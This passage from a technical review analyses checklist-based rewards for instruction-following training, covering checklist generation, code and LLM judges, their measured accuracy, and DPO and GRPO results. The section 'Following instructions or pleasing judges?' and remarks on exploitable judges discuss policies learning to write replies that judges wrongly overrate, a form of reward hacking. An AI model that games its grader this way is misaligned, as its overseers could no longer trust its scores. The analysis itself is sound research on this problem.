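Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters wrote the replies, and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the checklists. The researchers applied the method to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The resulting dataset, WildChecklists, covers about 80 times as many instructions as AdvancedIF.

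To compare the two methods, the researchers generated both kinds of checklist for the InFoBench instructions. They graded the lists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o graded the lists for all 500:

| Quality (%) | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
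| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better list | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The candidate-based lists were preferred overall in both evaluations and were rated slightly more objective and slightly less natural. For comprehensiveness, the candidate-based lists scored 8 points higher in the hand check, but the direct ones scored 4.4 points higher in GPT-4o's evaluation. The hand-checked gap may amount to very little. If each checklist received a single pass or fail for comprehensiveness, 82% against 74% means 41 lists against 37.

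The atomicity scores are harder to explain. The researchers found a large difference between the methods when they checked by hand, while GPT-4o judged nearly everything atomic. The easier instructions may differ from the rest, but GPT-4o may also have overlooked compound items. If it did, asking a model to check its own checklist for atomicity would do little good.

The more important comparison is what happens after training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preference pairs scored with each kind of list:

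| Test | Before training | Direct lists | Candidate-based lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench, share of items met | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, share of requirements met | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench, replies meeting every requirement | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

The paper reports an IFEval average of 76.9 for direct lists, but the four scores average 75.8. Candidate-based lists did better than direct lists on IFEval and on FollowBench, a benchmark whose instructions have increasing numbers of requirements. They had no advantage on InFoBench, possibly because it scores replies with items that experts split from the instruction, which are close to what a direct list contains.

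The paper suggests that the candidate-based lists helped more because they were more detailed and objective, or because they gave an already well-trained model information that the instruction alone did not. The importance weights could also have contributed, since the paper describes them only as part of the candidate-based method. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model, and the researchers warn that their IFEval scores varied enough for slight differences to be noise.

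The Rubricon method also shows the generator sample replies, but it starts with good ones. GPT-5.1 read replies from a strong model and wrote five draft checklists. Tkachenko and colleagues kept the draft on which the strong model's replies had the highest pass rate relative to a much weaker model's, then added and removed items. Starting from good replies helps avoid items that every current model would pass.

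### Training a generator on expert checklists

He and colleagues tried to get expert quality at a model's price. They collected several thousand expert checklists for prompts outside AdvancedIF and fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to produce such a checklist from a prompt. To test it, they compared its output with expert checklists that it had not seen, using a language model to decide which items meant the same thing. The comparison gives two numbers:

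precision = generated items that match an expert item ÷ all generated items

recall = expert items that match a generated item ÷ all expert items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The generator's F1 rose from 0.639 before training to 0.790 after it. For comparison, F1 is 0.8 when the expert and the generator each write ten items and eight of them match.

An F1 score does not show whether a generator misses items or adds unneeded ones. A generator that adds nothing but misses 35% of the expert items would score about 0.79, and so would one that finds every expert item but fills 35% of its list with extras. The missing items would let bad replies pass, while the extras would penalize good replies for things the expert did not require. He and colleagues publish only the combined score. They also do not report how closely two experts' lists would match, so it is unclear how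 much the generator could still improve.

Zhang and colleagues report that five methods that rely on prompting recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and that between 54% and 76% of the items these methods generated matched no human item. Even a method that wrote long lists, averaging 15.4 items per instruction, missed more than half of the human items. These results are not directly comparable to the 0.639 that Llama 4 Maverick achieved without special training, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult examples and their human lists include requirements that the instruction only implies. Some of the unmatched items may also be reasonable questions that the annotators did not consider essential.

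The difference still affected how accurately models judged replies. Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to pick the better reply in each pair, first with checklists the models had written themselves and then with human-written ones. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference 54.6% of the time with its own lists, where guessing would give 50%, and 82.9% of the time with human lists. The other six models gained between 22 and 27 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which the worse reply looked impressive, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

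Fine-tuning a generator is not always better than prompting a stronger model. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked replies from eight models with generated checklists and compared the rankings with those from expert checklists. The average correlation over four benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 for Rubricon, which uses GPT-5.1, and 0.25 and 0.17 for two trained generators. But the trained generators were far smaller than GPT-5.1 and received only the prompt. When the better of the two also received sample replies and any available reference material, its average rose to 0.30. A correlation of 0.43 is still only moderate agreement, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated lists.

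### Stated requirements and unstated expectations

A user who asks for a walking tour for elderly people probably wants rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Zhang and colleagues tell their annotators to include such items. The XIFBench rules would not allow either one, because the instruction does not state them.

Other strict methods make it even harder for the generator to invent requirements. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), a method for grading AI agents, requires every generated item to include a word-for-word quotation from the task, and it finalizes the checklist before anyone sees what the agent did. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, combines a general checklist for each type of task with at most two items for the particular instruction.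 Each of these items must be based on an explicit phrase or value, and the generator can choose not to add any.

Strict items make the reward easier to defend, because a developer can point to the words in the instruction that justify each one. They also keep the policy from learning habits that nobody requested. If the checklist for the question about teal required an explanation, training would favor longer answers to a question that needs one word.

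The lists in WildChecklists are looser. One instruction asks how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The published checklist has five items:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 |
| Has a logical flow | 90 |
| Covers multiple ways in which it does so | 80 |
| Contains no irrelevant information | 75 |
| Is concise | 75 |

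Only the first item restates the question, and it carries 100 of the 420 points. The other four describe what many people would call a good answer, but a user who wanted a long, thorough answer would disagree with the last. The generator did not give these unstated expectations much lower weights, which would have limited its influence.

The researchers also added one fixed item to every checklist, with a weight of 100. It requires the reply to address the request without excessive or off-topic information and to match the tone of the context. This item comes from the developers rather than from the user's request. It breaks the paper's rule that items be atomic, and for the dyspraxia question it partly repeats the items on relevance and concision.

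A checklist generator does the most damage when it guesses wrong about what the user expects but hasn't stated. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for Java code that converts SQL database queries to queries for MongoDB, another database system, in "all the cases". The human-written checklist required the reply to say that covering every case is unrealistic and to define a supported subset. The model's checklist instead required particular software libraries and a particular programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. As a result, the judge accepted code falsely presented as covering every case and rejected a limited solution that was presented honestly.

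A rule against unstated items would have removed the item about libraries, but it would not have fixed the checklist. "Does the code handle all cases?" is based on a direct quotation from the instruction, yet it still rewards a false claim of completeness if the judge believes the claim. The useful item, about admitting the limits, comes from knowledge of what is feasible, which is not in the instruction.

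Human annotators also have to guess what users want. In another of these examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human checklist requires the reply to ask for the missing information and forbids calculating with guessed values, so a reply that assumes 3% fails. Some users would prefer that reply if it stated the assumption, because they could see a rough figure immediately and correct the rate afterwards.

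## Who decides whether an item is met?

Before a checklist can produce a reward, a checker has to decide whether each reply meets each item. The checker can be a program, a general-purpose language model with a prompt for the task, or a language model trained for the job.

### Three kinds of checker

A checking program takes the text of the reply and returns true or false. Training needs too many programs for people to write, so a language model usually writes them. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a model lists the hard constraints in an instruction and writes a short Python function to check each one. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and writes a new version. This process does not catch functions that run but check the wrong thing.

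Peng and colleagues manually inspected the programs in VERIF's training data and found almost no errors. However, one of the sample functions they show the model has a small error. It should check that the word "huge" appears three times, but it counts every occurrence of those four letters, including those in "hugely".

A general-purpose judge gets a prompt with the instruction, the reply and the item. For the last hotel item, it reads the ten reviews and the summary, then answers whether the summary captures the overall sentiment and the key points. Nobody has to define "captures" in advance, so the judge can handle soft requirements, but two judges can disagree. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for reasons before the verdict raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on single items from 75.5% to 82.2%. This measure averages the accuracy on met and unmet items,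 so guessing would give 50%.

A trained judge works from a similar prompt, but its developers have fine-tuned it on example verdicts from people or from a stronger model.

Developers who use both code and a judge must also decide which one checks each item. Peng and colleagues have a model sort the requirements into hard ones for code and soft ones for the judge. The distinction is not clear-cut. They treat format as a hard constraint in their method but count it as soft in their dataset statistics, because a program cannot easily check some formats, such as a hierarchical structure.

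### What code and judges get right

Before training any models, Peng and colleagues compared these checkers in a pilot test. They used IFBench, the benchmark for reward methods from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name). It has 444 instructions with three to five constraints each. Every instruction comes with two replies, one that meets all the constraints and one that breaks at least one. A method succeeds if it picks the reply that meets all the constraints.

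| Method | Rejected reply breaks only hard constraints | Rejected reply breaks only soft requirements | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Reasoning judge alone (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Non-reasoning judge alone (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The judges are far better than code at assessing soft requirements but far worse at checking hard constraints. They had most trouble with keywords and length, which are easy for a program to check. Combining code and judges therefore gives the best overall result, but the score on soft requirements stays at 48.1%.

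Code's score of 13.2% is far below the 50% expected from picking a reply at random. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they count ties, but the score makes sense only if most ties count as failures. When two replies differ only in tone, a program that counts words will usually give both the same score.

The 48.1% is the share of pairs for which the judge both accepted the good reply and rejected the bad one, so its accuracy on single replies may be higher. A judge that was right about each reply 69% of the time, independently, would get both right for about 48% of pairs. So would a judge that accepted 95% of the good replies but rejected only half of the bad ones. The pilot can't distinguish these cases. In either case, the judge would give a training algorithm no signal or the wrong one for more than half of the pairs that differ in a soft requirement.

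Ties also complicate comparisons with other methods. Peng and colleagues tested ArmoRM, an ordinary learned reward model, on the same benchmark, and it averaged about 63% across the three difficulty levels, compared with 58.1% for code and judge together. A reward model's finely graded scores rarely tie, so it can pick the right reply by luck. Code checks still helped a lot, since removing them from a larger system built around ArmoRM lowered that system's accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%.

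The benchmark may contain errors. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and an automated check determined which met every constraint. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on soft requirements may therefore be reasonable disagreements with that check.

### Averaging many scores

VERIF sends each requirement to either code or the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses both on the same item where it can. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the reply from 0 to 100 on the item. It does this 25 times, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and the researchers average the scores. A model also writes a checking program if it is highly confident that code can check the item exactly. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of that result and the judge's average score.

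Suppose the judge gives each of two hotel replies an average of 80 for starting each review with "CUSTOMER" and a number, but one reply leaves out a number. The program gives that reply 0 and the other 100, so their final scores are 40 and 90. That gap of 50 points is half what the program's scores alone would give. It would be even smaller if the judge had mistakenly scored the faulty reply higher.

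Averaging helps when the program is wrong. In the Spanish greeting example, the program passed the garbled reply but the judge gave it 0, so averaging lowered the reply's score. When the program is reliable, such as a correct word counter, averaging mostly makes the score less accurate, because the judge is less reliable than the program.

Averaging more samples makes the judge's score steadier, but each extra sample helps less, because the typical random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If single scores are typically off by 20 points, the average of five is off by about 9 and the average of 25 by 4. Averaging does not remove errors that the judge makes every time.

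The researchers measured how long grading took on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, Nvidia chips for AI:

| Scores sampled per item | Grading time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 10 | 72 hours |
| 25 | 92 hours |

Grading with 25 samples took roughly 30 times as long as training a model on the resulting preference pairs, which took about three hours on the same kind of machine. Using five samples cut the grading time by more than half. Models trained with fewer samples did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent. They lost the most on requirements about content and about fitting a described situation. The steadier score from more samples therefore seems to matter most for ambiguous requirements, which are the main reason to use a judge.

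Under DPO, grading happens only once, but under GRPO it slows down every training step. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, each step produced 512 replies, and QwQ-32B needed about 180 seconds to judge them on eight H800 GPUs, which took up roughly 80% of the training time. They then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. It needed 120 seconds on a single GPU, or one-twelfth of the GPU time. The policy trained with this judge scored 80.0 on the strictest IFEval measure, compared with 84.5 for the one trained with QwQ-32B.

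Newer systems called decision models are cheaper still. They return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so a developer can measure their uncertainty without sampling many scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a decision model called Jev to make 5,003 judgments, which took 29 seconds and cost six cents. Three inexpensive language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much. On yes/no items about chemistry answers, Jev was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the language models. On yes/no items about health advice, Jev scored 77.1% and the language models scored between 70.4% and 79.6%.

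### Training a judge on expert verdicts

A small judge that copies a larger one also learns the larger one's mistakes. He and colleagues, at Meta, used people's verdicts instead. Annotators went through the checklists for model-written replies, marked every item as met or unmet, and gave a reason each time. Meta then trained Llama 4 Maverick as a judge in two stages:

1. The model learned to reproduce the annotators' reasons and verdicts for about 5,000 prompts.
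2. For about 14,000 prompts, the model wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of verdicts that matched the experts'. Matching them on six of seven items would earn 6/7.

The second stage uses a verifiable reward, because a program can compare the judge's yes or no with the expert's. The program does not check the judge's reasoning, so the judge can earn the full reward for a correct verdict even when its reasoning is bad.

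He et al. tested the judge on expert verdicts they had held back. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.515 before training, 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model without this training, scored 0.723.

F1 can measure how well a judge finds met items or unmet ones, and He and colleagues do not specify which they used. Unmet items seem more likely, because if more than 57% of the items were met, a judge that always answered yes would score above 0.728 at finding met items. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, report F1 for unmet items for a similar reason. In their benchmark, 66.3% of the items are met, so a judge that always answers yes is 66.3% accurate without finding any unmet items.

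To see what such scores could mean for training, suppose that one item in five is unmet and that the judge's precision and recall are equal. A judge with an F1 of 0.728 on unmet items would then miss 27% of them and wrongly fail about 7% of the met ones. It would still get 89% of all items right. For a checklist of eight items, an all-or-nothing reward and independent errors, the three versions of Meta's judge would give full credit this often:

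| Judge | F1 | Perfect reply | Reply that misses one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.515 | 36% | 20% |
| After the first stage | 0.656 | 49% | 18% |
| After the second stage | 0.728 | 57% | 17% |

On these assumptions, the untrained judge rewards a perfect reply less than twice as often as a near miss, while the fully trained judge does so more than three times as often. A policy could learn from this much clearer signal if the judge's errors were random. But the trained judge would still reward about one near miss in six, and F1 does not measure whether those near misses share a feature that a policy could learn to reproduce. He and colleagues do report, from examples, that the trained judge was harder to exploit than the untrained one.

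The paper does not report how often two experts agreed with each other, so it's unclear how much better a judge could do. o3-mini, the judge that scores the AdvancedIF test, agrees with experts about as well as the training judge does, so the test scores also contain considerable error.

### How accurate are newer judges?

*RubricEval*, from March 2026, tests judges on single items from instruction-following benchmarks. Pan and colleagues first had four models judge whole checklists and discarded every item all four agreed on. They then gave the models the remaining items one at a time. The items the four now agreed on became the Easy set. Two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments for the rest, and the items those two agreed on became the Hard set.

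GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the Easy set but only 56.0% on the Hard set, close to guessing. On the Hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary items, since the benchmark contains only disputed ones. The comparison between models is also uneven. o3 had an advantage because it helped write the Hard labels, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 55.7%, was one of the four models whose disagreement determined which items went into the Hard set. Two people who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85.0% of them, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

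Accuracy also varied with the type of item:

| Type of item | GPT-4o | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on quantity | 68.7% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Order of elements | 61.3% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| General quality | 72.5% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| Staying in a role | 72.0% | 77.6% | 81.6% |

GPT-4o did worst on items that require counting or checking an order, much like the judges in the VERIF pilot. The reasoning model o3-mini did better on those items than on others. Better reasoning seems to have fixed much of the trouble with hard constraints, but o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o at judging style and tone.

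The highest scores come from a benchmark with clearer items. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as an individual annotator. However, the benchmark excludes items that depend on subjective preference or lack a fixed answer. The results show that judges can match people on well-defined items, but they are weaker evidence about how well judges assess tact or tone.

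The judges mostly erred by accepting a partly met requirement as fully met or by demanding something the item did not require. Prompting them more strictly, to require explicit and complete satisfaction, did not reliably help. It raised the coding score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A developer therefore has to test a prompt with the judge that will use it.

The choice of judge can also change how good a policy appears. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same replies from one model. When the judges read whole checklists and gave no reasons, the average share of requirements they counted as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged requirements separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

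### One call per item or one for the whole list

A judge can answer all items in one call or answer each in a separate call. VERIF's judge instead gives one verdict on all the soft requirements together, and that verdict determines half of the reward. A reply can therefore lose half its reward over one misjudged requirement, and the developer cannot see which requirement it was.

Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they checked each item in a separate call. When giving reasons, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% when it read the whole checklist at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. But the way they chose the items favors separate calls. Every item had caused disagreement when judges read whole checklists, and the Easy items were those on which the same judges agreed once they read them separately. On the Hard set, the advantage was only four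 to five points.

In later studies, the effect of combining items in one call varied with the material. It made little difference in Peng and colleagues' tests on research reports. On the much longer coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. Dücker and colleagues studied a judge that opens the files an agent has produced, such as spreadsheets for investment bankers. Its F1 was 0.858 with 64 items per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four, so F1 did not steadily improve as groups got smaller.

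The extra cost of separate calls also varies. For Rao and Callison-Burch's mostly short texts, separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Dücker and colleagues' judge had to inspect the files again in every session, and going from 64 items per session to four raised the cost from $9.87 to $71.85. Separate calls are therefore fairly affordable for short replies to ordinary instructions, and the evidence, though imperfect, suggests they are more accurate.

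Judging each item in a separate call also keeps earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. In a single call, a judge that has just approved several items may be more likely to approve the next, much as human graders let a good overall impression influence their marks on individual qualities. A misleading sentence in the reply can still affect every separate call.

Using several different judges is a possible remedy, but judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors Jev was most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Most ratings in their study used scales with several levels, and some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions that only the human raters knew.

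Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, which they call surprisingly low. But accurate judges make few errors, so even a small overlap can exceed chance. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, errors made independently at the same rates would overlap by only about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. A panel of these judges would correct many individual mistakes, but its members would still be wrong together three to four times as often as chance predicts.

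## Does training on checklists improve instruction following?

Models usually score better on tests of instruction following after training on checklist rewards, but the gains range from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Much of that spread comes from how researchers trained the model and whether code or a language model graded the test. Three studies from 2025 provide most of the evidence. In one, researchers trained a small model with DPO on a fixed set of reply pairs. In the other two, they used reinforcement learning, with a judge grading new replies throughout training.

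### One round of DPO on real requests

The researchers behind *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already followed instructions fairly well. They trained it in four steps:

1. For each of 130,000 requests from WildChat, the model wrote two replies, at a setting that made them vary.
2. The 72-billion-parameter judge, with help from checking programs, scored both replies on every item. The weighted average of the item scores became the reply's total.
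3. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose replies differed most on at least one item, or about 52,000 pairs.
4. In each pair, the reply with the higher total became the chosen one, and DPO went through the pairs twice.

The third step removes pairs whose two responses are too similar to teach the model much. The exact rule matters little, since selecting pairs by the difference in their total scores worked about as well when the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of them. Discarding 90% hurt the results badly under either rule.

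The researchers then repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better reply. They replaced the checklist with each of two learned reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork, the latter being the model that gave two similar sentences about a forest very different scores. They also had the 72-billion-parameter judge score replies without a checklist, either by giving one overall score or by rating four general qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Finally, they trained a copy of the small model to imitate the large model's replies.

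| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Same judge, four general qualities | 80.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
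| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Imitating the large model | 73.5 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 29.2 | 33.3 |

The InFoBench column shows the share of items met, the FollowBench column shows the share of replies that meet every requirement, and the IFEval column shows the average of its four scores. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests. A judge compares the model's replies with GPT-4's, and the figures include a correction for style or length.

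Two cells differ from the published averages. The paper reports 76.0 for Skywork on IFEval, but the four scores average 76.4. It reports 72.6 for the four general qualities on FollowBench, but the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1. Three of those five scores match those in the overall-score row, so at least one number was probably copied incorrectly.

Training on checklists was the only method that improved all five scores, whichever FollowBench figure is right. Imitating the large model lowered all five, so the gains did not come simply from exposure to a stronger model.

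### The same judge without a checklist

The row for one overall score comes closest to isolating the effect of the checklist, because both methods used the same judge, the same number of samples and most of the same prompt. Training on the overall score lowered the InFoBench result from 78.1 to 76.1, while training on checklists raised it to 84.1.

The checklist version also benefited from checking programs and from items that a model wrote after seeing flawed replies, but further experiments in the paper suggest that neither explains the whole gap. Without the programs, the checklist model scored 73.8 on FollowBench, still 3.5 points above the model trained on overall scores. On InFoBench, which itself scores item by item, lists split directly from the instruction worked just as well as those written after seeing flawed replies, and much better than overall scores. On IFEval, which uses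 code to check replies, the directly split lists did hardly better than overall scores (75.8 against 75.2).

The benefit may also shrink as judges improve. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, once with checklist verdicts and once with a single yes or no for the whole reply. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the checklist version scored 84.2 on IFEval and the single-verdict version scored 80.8. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the checklist version scored 85.0 and the single-verdict version 85.6. The larger judge could apparently check all the requirements at once, at least for the explicit constraints in this dataset.

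### Where other methods did better

Skywork scored higher than checklists on both tests of general requests, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on Arena-Hard. Those tests measure which reply is better overall, which is what reward models learn to predict. ArmoRM came within 0.6 points of checklists on InFoBench and scored higher on AlpacaEval. A developer who cares mainly about overall preference could reasonably choose Skywork and accept lower scores on FollowBench and IFEval.

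Checklist scores are also worse than ArmoRM at predicting which of two replies people prefer. On the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test of that ability, they were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% for ArmoRM. A reward can evidently be less accurate on this test and still do more to improve how a model follows detailed instructions. The researchers cite earlier work that also found little connection between a reward model's accuracy and its value in training.

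Results changed when they started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been through instruction training:

| Training of the base model | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Imitating replies in WildChat | 79.5 | 55.8 | 43.1 |
| Checklists | 80.5 | 51.7 | 46.2 |

Imitation beat training on checklists by four points on FollowBench and by 12 points on its hardest level. One plausible reason is that DPO only compares replies that the model already writes. If both replies to a hard instruction are poor, the chosen reply is still a poor example, whereas imitation can supply a good example.

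Removing the checking programs lowered the instruction-trained model's FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8 but raised the base model's from 51.7 to 55.3. On requirements about content, the instruction-trained model scored 60.0 before training, 66.4 after training with both the judge and the programs, 59.2 with the programs alone and 55.2 with the judge alone. It is hard to see why adding programs that check format and keywords to the judge would raise the content score by about 11 points.

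The researchers see the gain on content as a sign that checklists make a model attend to the whole instruction. But the content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests that the test set had 125 instructions. If so, the rise from 60.0 to 66.4 is eight more successful replies, and some of the differences between scores are probably due to chance.

### GRPO with code and a judge

Before training with GRPO, Peng and colleagues checked whether their models could benefit from it. The chance that at least one of 64 replies to an IFEval prompt passed was more than 20 percentage points higher than the chance that a single reply did. The models could already write correct replies, but not reliably, and reinforcement learning can make such replies more common.

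Their training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements, about 78% of them soft. To create each instruction, they showed a language model an existing instruction and reply, asked it for requirements that the reply already met, and added these to the instruction. Because one reply had met them all, the requirements seldom conflicted. A script derived the length limits from the reply's length.

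The reward was the average of two all-or-nothing verdicts, one from code on the hard constraints and one from the judge on the soft requirements. Peng and colleagues used it to train two models: the Tülu 3 checkpoint from the end of supervised training, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after | Reasoning model, before | Reasoning model, after |
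|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, every requirement) | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF (third message) | 40.3 | 54.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench (system prompts) | 33.2 | 54.7 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| FollowBench (share of requirements) | 62.0 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench (many constraint types) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |

The gains extend to benchmarks that differ from the training data, which had only single messages in English. Multi-IF uses conversations in several languages, and SysBench tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions.

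The finished Tülu 3 is a useful comparison because its developers trained it from the same starting point as the new model, using about 271,000 DPO pairs and reinforcement learning on rewards from code. It scores well below the new model on IFEval (79.7) and SysBench (48.9). The two are level on CFBench, and the finished Tülu 3 is slightly ahead on FollowBench, with 70.3.

Training on checklists mostly preserved the models' other skills. Tülu 3 improved from 78.8 to 83.4 on a test of school mathematics, and its largest loss on any of the seven general benchmarks was 0.4 points. The reasoning model lost 1.4 points on competition mathematics and 1.1 on AlpacaEval but improved on the other five benchmarks.

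### Meta's large model

He et al. trained a much stronger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with their generated checklists, their trained judge and an all-or-nothing reward. Its average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4 to 58.1, or roughly 110 more of the 1,645 replies meeting every item. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations with human-written items, its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. That test has only 273 prompts, so the gain is about eight replies. Its IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0.

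AdvancedIF was also the most favorable of the three tests. Surge supplied the prompts for both the training set and the benchmark, so the model was trained on the kind of request the test contains.

### Following instructions or pleasing judges?

In both the DPO study and Meta's, checklist training raised scores more on tests graded by a language model than on IFEval, which uses code to check responses. In the DPO study, scores rose 6.0 points on InFoBench and 3.9 on FollowBench, which relies mostly on a language model for grading, but 1.3 on IFEval. In Meta's study, scores rose 6.7 and 2.9 points on the two tests that o3-mini graded, and 0.1 on IFEval.

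The worrying explanation is that the models partly learned to write replies that judges overrate. Different judges often make the same mistakes, so the test judge may overrate the same replies as the training judge. IFEval checks replies with programs, such as word counters, that don't make these mistakes, so its score would stay the same.

The pattern could also arise because the tests measure different skills, and because IFEval leaves strong models little room to improve. He et al. describe IFEval as saturated, which is a reasonable explanation for a model that starts at 89.9. Saturation does not explain the result of the DPO study, whose model started at 77.3, because the similarly sized Tülu 3 model averaged 88.1 on the same four scores after GRPO. The difference in skills is a better explanation there. Real requests mostly contain requirements about content, and practice on those may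 do little for a model's ability to avoid commas or repeat a keyword three times.

One way to separate the two explanations is to train on a judge's verdicts alone and then test with code. A model that had learned only to please the judge should gain nothing. Peng and colleagues ran this experiment with Tülu 3 as one of several variations on their reward:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
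|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft, hard ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

When a judge scored every requirement, IFEval rose by 13.3 points, compared with 16.1 for the full method. Surprisingly, training on soft requirements alone raised IFEval slightly more than training on hard constraints alone. Practice in meeting soft requirements seems to carry over to hard ones. There was less carryover in the other direction, since the model trained only on code checks fell below its starting score on CFBench.

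Dash and colleagues tested whether training on checklists improves instruction following, using 56,339 prompts whose requirements all belong to the 25 types in IFEval. Programs could check every requirement, but the checklist reward didn't use them. Instead, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist from each prompt, and an open model from OpenAI judged the items. After 500 steps of GRPO with the larger version of the judge, Command R7B's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 85.0. Training on the programs' verdicts instead raised it to 88.9, so the checklist reward produced about three-quarters of the gain from perfect checking. Because code graded the test, the gain can't be explained by the model learning to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

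The judge managed this despite many errors. On replies from the starting model, it passed about 29% of the unmet items and failed 14% of the met ones. If those errors were independent of everything else in the reply, the expected reward would still rise with true success, but by 0.57 per unit rather than the 0.85 in the hotel example.

Shorter runs of 200 steps show where the remaining quarter went. Dash and colleagues varied who wrote the checklists and who judged them, and measured IFEval each time:

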